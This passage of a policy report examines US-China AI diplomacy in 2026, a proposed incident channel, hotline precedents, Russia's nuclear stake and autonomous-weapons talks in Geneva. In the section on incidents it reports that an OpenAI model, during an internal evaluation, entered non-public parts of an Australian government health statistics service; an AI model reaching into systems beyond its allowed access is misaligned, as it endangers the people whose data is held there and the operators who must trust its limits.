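| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
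| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of the term |

The two governments' sentences match so closely that officials probably negotiated a common text and let each side choose its own term for the technology. The White House said Xi had accepted Trump's term, but Beijing kept using "AI" in its own announcements.

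The difference in wording has little practical effect for now. Under the order that Trump signed three days after the fact sheet came out, SI means what American law already called AI, so both versions cover the same systems. If Congress adopts a narrower definition, the American version of the channel might apply only to very advanced models, while the Chinese version would still cover all AI. A self-driving lorry crash caused by faulty software would then count as an incident under the Chinese version but not under the American one.

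The Chinese list also records that the two armed forces want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had promised to speed up this work. The memorandum matters for AI too, because an officer who suspects that a foreign model is attacking a radar network will want to contact another officer rather than a finance ministry.

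### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed exactly what it meant.

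Nobody has published a list of these guardrails, and the report needs some caution. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, also wrote that the leaders had agreed to maintain their tariff truce, but AsiaOne reported two days later that the fate of the truce was still open. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports a broader agreement to map out an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a term that Chinese and American officials have long understood differently.

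The most specific claim about Shenzhen comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on a rule for military AI. His wording of the rule varied during the interview. He said first that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human being involved.

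The version requiring humans to take part in *any* decision would bar a drone from picking its own target, but the version covering only the launch of *major* operations would let a general order an attack and leave every later choice to machines. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, although Bessent's rule covers many more weapons.

China does not appear to have confirmed the military point by early December. Xi would have little reason to reject it, since he has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control. But China has not said which of Bessent's versions it accepts, if any. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the rule would work. The two countries have argued for decades over oral assurances that only one of them wrote down.

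It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, two days before the presidents met, neither government had announced a date for it. The Korea Times had assumed in September that the exchange meant the Shenzhen meeting itself, and Bessent said beforehand that the meeting would "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Officials may also have met without announcing it, or missed the deadline. There seem to be no reports of a separate session.

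### Global rules and human control

The two presidents sounded far apart in public. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against its risks. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and headlines such as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) drew the same contrast between the two presidents. On the US government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the administration says that the country is in a race for super intelligence and that "we intend to win it."

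Their positions are closer than this suggests, because Xi has not offered to limit Chinese AI either. In Washington he proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and guard against misuse. China could do all of this while building the most powerful models it can. The two sides disagree mainly about who should write the rules. In July Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, where China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times (2026). American officials could reasonably expect Beijing to strongly influence any rules that emerged from such a group.

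Each government has also suspected that calls for restraint are a trick by the other. In September, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off a public debate about extinction, and Trump dismissed such fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Chinese officials and state media called the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "fearmongering" meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Chinese commentators had already interpreted Washington's interest in talks as a sign that it feared losing.

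Both governments softened their tone within weeks. On 28 September, Beijing called the new dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The suspicion had not stopped them from agreeing to talk, but it would be a bigger obstacle to agreeing on a limit, because cheating by the other side would do more harm under a limit than in talks.

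### What would happen after an incident

Bessent described the channel as a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what a notification would contain. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that these questions were still open. The governments had not said who would staff the channel or what either should do after receiving a warning.

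An incident in June 2026 shows why such details matter. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, OpenAI would have had to notice and then tell the US government. An American official would have had to decide that the intrusion was serious enough to report to China, even without evidence that records had been reached. A Chinese official would then have had to judge whether the report was true, perhaps by asking for logs that OpenAI would prefer to keep secret.

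Christopher LaRoche worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has made the same point about cyber incidents involving AI.

A warning would reduce this danger only if the receiving side believed it. Suppose Chinese technicians find an American model in a government network and think an accident and an attack equally likely, and that Washington promptly reports 90% of accidents but also passes off 30% of its attacks as accidents. The chance that the intrusion was an attack then falls from 50% to 25% if a warning arrives, and rises to 88% if none does.

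A dependable channel would thus make silence more alarming than it is now. If a company noticed an accident too late, the accident could look more hostile than if the channel had never existed. If Washington reported only half of its accidents in time, silence would raise the chance of an attack to just 58%, but a warning would lower it only to 38%. The channel therefore needs companies to report accidents quickly to their own government, as Barnett recommends for other reasons. Neither the White House nor Beijing mentioned companies in what they published about the channel.

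Bessent spoke of each government reporting on its own models. China would have a further difficulty doing this because Moonshot publishes the weights of its best models. If someone in a third country ran Kimi K3.1 Pro and it broke into an American bank, the Chinese government might not know.

The dialogue could settle some of this. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China did not list those subjects in its public summary. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could slow even this. The published agenda does not include a cap on training, chips or capabilities.

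### The record of earlier hotlines

Some commentators generously compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, American and Soviet leaders exchanged about twenty messages over that line. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the carrier planes he was sending were going to the ship's aid. Ideally, an AI incident channel would work the same way, letting one side explain an alarming event before the other had to guess what it meant.

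Hotlines between the United States and China have a worse record. The two presidents have had one since 1998. In 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, President Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, who did not take a call from him for about a week.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. For hours, American diplomats could not get senior Chinese officials to answer their calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until Washington delivered a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing. The two countries had signed an agreement on military safety at sea three years earlier, but it provided for meetings and did not require either side to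 answer the other's calls.

The American and Chinese armed forces opened their own telephone link in 2008. China cancelled several kinds of military talks in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Biden and Xi did not agree to restore high-level military contacts until November 2023.

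The 2015 hacking agreement may be the closest precedent, because it also dealt with computers and private companies. It came with a hotline and a dialogue between ministers, who met three times before Obama left office. The first Trump administration replaced that dialogue with a new one, which was held in October 2017 and then lapsed.

Specialists usually give two explanations for China's silences. One is that Chinese officials have little authority to speak in a crisis until the party leadership has settled its position. The other is that Chinese officers want American ships and planes to stop operating close to China, and have argued that crisis rules make those operations safer. The first explanation applies fully to AI, and the delay may do more harm there because software can cause damage in minutes. The second should apply less, because a warning about a runaway model would not help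 the United States patrol China's coast.

Direct contact has sometimes worked. In October 2020 and again in January 2021, General Mark Milley telephoned his Chinese counterpart to reassure him that the United States was not about to attack, because American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared it was. Milley called before anyone had died or lost face, which is a good argument for using the AI channel early and often, for small incidents as well as serious ones.

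Washington and Moscow designed their hotline to carry written text, so it did not depend on a leader's willingness to talk. In 1987 they also agreed to open centres, staffed day and night, to exchange routine notices about missile launches and inspections. A similar channel for AI between Washington and Beijing would need a few dozen officials and an agreed form for notices, but the two governments have announced neither.

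### Unofficial dialogues

Experts outside government have met much more regularly than officials. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run talks on AI and national security since 2019. The participants have written a shared glossary of AI terms, while the two governments cannot agree on a name for their own forum. Edelman credits unofficial talks of this kind with dispelling fears about AI in nuclear command before the Lima statement. If he is right, private experts helped produce the clearest principle the two governments have endorsed, though it took about five years.

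Scientists have gone further than governments. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao signed a list of red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers. The group has met several times since. Its list would set real limits if governments adopted it, but neither Washington nor Beijing has taken it up.

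Staff from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. The National Committee on US–China Relations, the New York organisation where Bessent gave his November speech, runs a dialogue on the digital economy. The committee's consensus document (NCUSCR, 2026) compares the two countries' industrial policies and is more about trade than safety.

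A small group of people have learned each other's vocabulary at these meetings and can advise their governments. But the meetings tend to attract people who already favour cooperation, so agreement among them is weak evidence of what a general or a trade negotiator would accept.

### First steps or a substitute

Many Chinese scholars and some Americans see the recent meetings as the start of broader cooperation. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising" and said the Beijing summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework. After the Washington summit, analysts told CBS News that the new working groups mattered, despite the lack of a breakthrough, because they could keep disputes from escalating. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy,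 said the two sides might begin with easy subjects, by which he meant farm trade, and build trust for harder ones.

The sequence has some precedent. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban less than two months later. But both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the two governments. The hotline was not yet working when the test ban was signed, so it can have done little to bring about the treaty. The first limits on long-range missiles took another nine years. In Scher and colleagues' plan, too, limits follow because leaders become more worried, not because meetings naturally lead to treaties.

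Sceptics think the talks serve other purposes. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that future contacts would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's emphasis on stability as an attempt to gain time and avoid new tariffs and export controls. In remarks that fit this view, Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

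A dialogue could become a substitute for limits if it let leaders claim that they had dealt with the problem. There is little sign of that yet, mainly because neither government was considering a limit that the dialogue could replace. There is also little evidence that the dialogue is a first step toward limits. In the 30 months between Geneva and Shenzhen, the two countries lost one channel, promised another and added a second principle, but agreed on nothing that either could enforce.

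The channel would be worth having even without a treaty, since it could prevent a war over a misunderstanding. It would look more like preparation for a limit on AI if the governments published a definition of an incident, ran a joint exercise or told each other where their largest data centres are. It would also need permanent staff to keep it working after the leaders change. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but his term ends in January 2029.

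Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The reported agenda is trade. They still have to settle tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to a truce that expires on 10 January. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to strain relations. Because the AI talks have so far been part of the trade talks, a failure in Miami could stop both.

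## Russia and the difficulty of a three-party agreement

Russia has no part in the AI talks between Washington and Beijing, and its AI industry gives it little claim to one. No Russian model is near the frontier, and Russia's economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But Russia has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, about as many as the United States and roughly eight times as many as China, so a US-China agreement would leave out a country that could destroy either of them.

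### Russia's AI policy and its chips

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students in a televised lesson that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added that he didn't want anyone to have a monopoly, and that if Russia led, it would share the technology as it shares its nuclear technology. Western writers have quoted the first remark ever since as evidence of a race, but they mention the others less often.

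Putin qualified the remark on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, a Russian conference. According to RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026), he now says that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority, because people and autonomous systems also have to work together. This view is convenient for him because Russia has no frontier model.

Russian policy aims at self-reliance. Putin told the conference that Russia should train its models on Russian values, since foreign AI would otherwise suggest someone else's values to millions of people. Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026) reported that he described this as a matter of sovereignty over "our thinking" as well as technological independence. He also said that Russia must itself control the safety and behaviour of its foundation models, according to *Путин*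 (2026) by the state broadcaster RT. A government with that policy might let foreigners count its chips but would probably refuse to let them test its models.

Russia is far from self-reliant in hardware. Its factories make the kind of chips that were advanced about 20 years ago, and TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Buyers have found ways around the sanctions. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia about 1,100 of Dell's most advanced AI servers in five months. With eight processors each, the servers held nearly 9,000 chips roughly comparable to Nvidia's H100. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, these chips could perform enough computation to reach the threshold of MIRI's proposed training ban in a little over three days, but would need about four and a half years to match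 the computation used to train Grok 4. Russia has other chips too, but it would need many such deliveries to compete at the frontier.

China has offered some help. In January 2025 the Kremlin published Putin's instruction to his government and Sberbank to cooperate with China on AI, and Sberbank soon said it was planning joint research with Chinese scientists. There is little public evidence that the two countries train large models together. China is short of advanced chips itself, and Chinese companies that supply Russia risk American sanctions.

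Russia has probably gained more from Chinese models that anyone can download. The Russian bank T-Bank, for example, built its T-Pro models on Alibaba's Qwen.

### How AI could threaten nuclear forces

Russia has a stake in other countries' AI even if its own remains weak. Nuclear deterrence works if rivals believe that enough of a state's weapons would survive a first strike, and that its leaders could still order their use. AI could weaken both beliefs. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) examines these risks in a nuclear order that now has three major powers instead of two, and divides them into effects on nuclear command, effects on the balance of forces, and the entanglement of conventional AI systems with nuclear ones.

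Nuclear command includes the systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warns that AI will speed up warfare and leave less time for judgement, and that commanders may have to choose from a list of responses written by an algorithm. People under stress also tend to trust a machine over themselves. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. A system that could explain its conclusions fluently might have persuaded him that the attack was real.

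The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* notes that Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons leave the United States less time to check an alert. This makes the United States more likely to misjudge one.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes a calmer view, arguing that armed forces are spending billions on AI but not to make nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to delegate those decisions. In China, only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a nuclear launch.

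Soviet history partly supports this. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack and were willing to automate a good deal of their response. They built Perimeter, a system for passing on a launch order even if an attack had killed them, but left the final decision to officers in a bunker. A leader who keeps AI out of the launch decision may still rely on it for warnings and intelligence.

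The balance of forces depends on whether weapons can survive an attack. Submarines and mobile missile launchers are safe mainly because they are hard to find, and AI could combine satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals to find them. Suppose an attacker could destroy 95% of a rival's warheads and intercept up to 40 of the rest with missile defences. A country with 1,500 warheads ready to use would have 75 left after the attack, and 35 would get through. A country with 600 would have 30 left, and none would get through. The same advance in AI would therefore worry China, which has the smaller arsenal, much sooner than Russia.

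American missile defence adds to the worry. Trump announced a large expansion of it, the "Golden Dome", in January 2025. A threatened country can hide its weapons better, as Fearon argues, but it can also build more warheads, as China is doing.

Entanglement is the least hypothetical of these risks. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to attack Russian air bases, and damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said the drones could continue with the help of AI if they lost their signal. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such an attack need not escalate. But the bombers were only one part of Russia's nuclear forces, and Moscow knew who had attacked and why. It might react differently if something unknown disabled its warning satellites.

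According to CNAS, the danger of any of these uses depends on what humans still do, whether AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it helps attackers more than defenders. A program that sorts radar data for analysts who also have other sources is fairly safe, but it would be much more dangerous as a president's only source.

Most of these dangers don't require AGI. A modest model could learn to recognise missile launchers in satellite photographs, so a cap that only restricts much larger training runs would leave that danger in place. Governments would have to agree on how they use AI, and Russia would have to be a party to that agreement.

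### Whether a US–China limit needs Russia

The case for including Russia is weaker for a limit on AGI itself. One concern is that a party could hide computing power there. China, for example, could put a secret cluster in Siberia, where American inspectors would have no rights under a two-party agreement. But China would have to trust Russia with a very valuable secret and get the chips there unnoticed. If inspectors tracked new chips from the factory, the cluster would have to use old or smuggled ones. The agreement could also make each party responsible for its chips wherever they were.

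Theft of AI models is a more familiar danger. In 2020 Russian intelligence broke into several US government agencies through software from the company SolarWinds, and in January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the same hackers had been reading its executives' emails. A stolen model would be more useful during a pause, because nobody would be releasing a better one. However, Russia can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so stealing a model would put it little more than three months ahead of where it is now, unless American companies were keeping much stronger models to themselves.

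Russia could also sabotage monitoring equipment, or plant false evidence that China was cheating, if it wanted the agreement to fail. A Russian signature would give little protection against theft or sabotage, since governments rarely stop spying on their treaty partners, and better security at the data centres would help more.

The most serious argument concerns nuclear weapons. Russia's published doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use in response to an attack on sites whose loss would undermine its ability to retaliate. If Moscow thought that an American or Chinese AI was about to make such an attack possible, it could threaten to use its nuclear weapons while it still had them. This gives Russia something close to a veto over any project to build superintelligence for military dominance.

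Russia would not necessarily use that veto against a limit. An agreement that kept both Washington and Beijing from building superintelligence would make Russia safer, whether or not Russia signed it. The danger would come later, if the two countries raised the limit together and left Russia facing two superior powers instead of one. Plan A's last step, putting nuclear missiles under AI control, could hardly happen without Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

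Russia, however, lacks the compute to develop AGI on its own. There is also a precedent for proceeding without a nuclear state that is not ready to join. France and China refused to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and China tested its first bomb the next year, but the treaty survived because neither country could change the balance between its main parties.

Russia's weakness may not last if algorithms keep improving. At the threefold yearly gain assumed earlier, about 16 months of progress could allow the 9,000 chips in the Indian shipments to train a model matching Grok 4 in a year. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so this would not put Russia ahead of anyone today, but further progress might eventually do so if the United States and China had stopped. A pause of a year or two could therefore probably work without Russia, but the decades-long halt that MIRI proposes would need Russia to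 take part.

Russia would lose little by joining an agreement early, since it isn't winning the race it would be giving up. The United States and China could offer it chips in monitored data centres in return. But the United States would have to relax sanctions it imposed over the war in Ukraine, and Congress and European governments would resist that.

### Why China refuses three-way nuclear cuts

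The three countries' attempts to bargain together have so far been discouraging. Since New START expired in February 2026, Trump has wanted a new treaty that includes China, but Beijing has consistently refused to join talks on reductions. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* explains that China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000.

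A third party also makes it harder to agree on numbers. Some American strategists want enough weapons to deter Russia and China at once. CNAS's *Charting the New Nuclear Age* considers this "two-nuclear-peer" problem. As the Russian commentator Vladimir Ovchinsky summarises it in *На пути к новой ядерной эре* (2026), Russia and China could seriously strain American forces even without coordinating. But if Washington insisted on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Moscow insisted on as many as Washington, both demands could be met only if China had none. Fewer weapons might be enough to deter both, which would make the problem easier, but the two superpowers would still have to agree on how many.

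Other countries further complicate a three-party agreement. Moscow has often said that future limits should account for British and French nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron announced plans in March to enlarge France's arsenal.

China refuses a limit on warheads because a freeze would make its inferiority permanent, and it might refuse a limit on AI for the same reason. Its decision would depend largely on what kind of limit the United States and Russia propose.

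| Type of limit | Nuclear warheads | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | China keeps just over 600, the others more than 5,000 each | The United States keeps its large lead in chips |
| Equal percentage cuts | Halving every arsenal leaves China with about 300 against 2,500 | Halving every stock of chips leaves the ratio unchanged |
| The same ceiling for everyone | China can build up until it reaches the ceiling | American companies have to stop first, and Chinese ones can catch up |

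A country that is behind has reason to dislike the first two and to like the third, a common ceiling. A cap on the size of any single training run is a common ceiling, so Beijing might accept one for AI even though it rejects nuclear reductions. Washington would then object, as Britain and the United States did when Japan asked for a common ceiling on fleets in the 1930s.

China's nuclear position shows that even a common ceiling may not be enough to secure a three-party agreement. China could presumably ask for a ceiling at New START's level of 1,550 deployed warheads, which would leave it room to grow, but it has not agreed to negotiate. One likely reason is that a country with few weapons depends on rivals not knowing where they all are, so inspections would be riskier for China than for the United States or Russia. Beijing may object to inspections of its scarce AI chips for the same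 reason.

AI arms control differs from nuclear arms control in other ways. China's nuclear arsenal is about an eighth the size of America's, but its AI models are only months behind. A few hundred warheads that can survive an attack may be enough for deterrence, and China can add more at its own pace whatever the others do. Nobody knows whether second place in AI would be similarly safe. If AI began to improve itself, the leader could pull ahead too fast for the follower to respond, so a freeze before then could protect the follower. A government may also fear losing control of its own AI, a risk that does not arise from building more warheads.

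Mistaken beliefs may matter as well as the number of weapons. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) that widening gaps in perception increasingly drive the nuclear relationship between China and the United States, more than deliberate strategy does. If so, talks about intentions could be useful well before either side is ready to discuss limits on weapons.

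### The three-way summit in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for the first three-way summit of the United States, China and Russia. They spent less than 90 minutes together. Their declaration has two sentences on nuclear issues, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. The leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and that states must never fight one, and they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no treaty talks.

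The declaration does not mention AI. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for it in their separate meeting, but AsiaOne's *Trump's personalised diplomacy hits its limits with 3-way summit* (2026) found no sign that the leaders had narrowed their differences on the subject.

Some of the declaration's wording has a poor record. The same three governments, with Britain and France, issued the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. The leaders also committed to "strategic stability", a term they define differently. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would have to comply with it.

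Bonnie Glaser, in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral*, nevertheless thinks the promised dialogue could matter. Talks on reducing risk are more achievable than cuts because they would not require China to limit its arsenal. She suggests they could cover crisis communication, nuclear doctrine, possible nuclear tests and the dangers of new technologies. AI is most likely to enter three-party diplomacy through such talks.

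The obvious first step would be for Russia to join the American and Chinese statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House thinks agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. Kimball proposes a binding version of the statement, along with technical talks on "firebreaks" that would automatically stop an AI system from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. These measures would not slow the development of AGI, but they also would not require any government to reveal its best models or accept a smaller arsenal.

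American allies reacted badly to the summit. European leaders met in Berlin the same day to show support for Ukraine, and were indignant that Trump had called Putin a friend while leaving Europe out. Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany said the meeting was apparently "first and foremost a photo op". Lotz (2026) reported in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that allies had feared beforehand that Trump would stray from nuclear weapons to other subjects or strengthen the two autocrats. The three leaders at the summit also declared that the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest and includes most of America's allies as members, must not abuse its jurisdiction.

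Alienating other governments could matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China control about nine-tenths of the world's warheads, but not the supply of advanced chips. Inspectors tracking chips from the factory would need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea much more than Russia's. Three-party talks that pleased Russia but alienated those governments would make an AI agreement harder to verify.

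### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

Russia has already shown how a minor AI power can hold up rules on AI. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, and its 128 parties met in Geneva in the week after 16 November to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

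*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority's proposal grew weaker. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", which few delegates could explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, and left open whether it would be binding.

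Løvold's newsletter comes from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more positive. She called the outcome a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

China's position is more ambiguous. In October its arms control chief, Sun Xiaobo, told the UN that weapons must remain under human control and that countries should avoid an AI arms race (China Daily, *China urges stronger arms control cooperation*, 2026). He also called for "differentiated regulation", meaning different rules for different systems. Beijing has said since 2018 that it favours banning fully autonomous weapons, but its 2018 definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once they have started.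 Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would restrict China very little.

Which country objects depends on the subject. China refuses to discuss the nuclear reductions that the United States wants, while the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. Including Russia in an AGI agreement would add another government that could refuse, and Russia has few AI companies that a deadlock could hurt.

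Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons can still negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. When talks under that convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to a separate process, and they agreed on a ban the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. A limit on AGI could likewise start without Russia, but it would need both the United States and China from the beginning.
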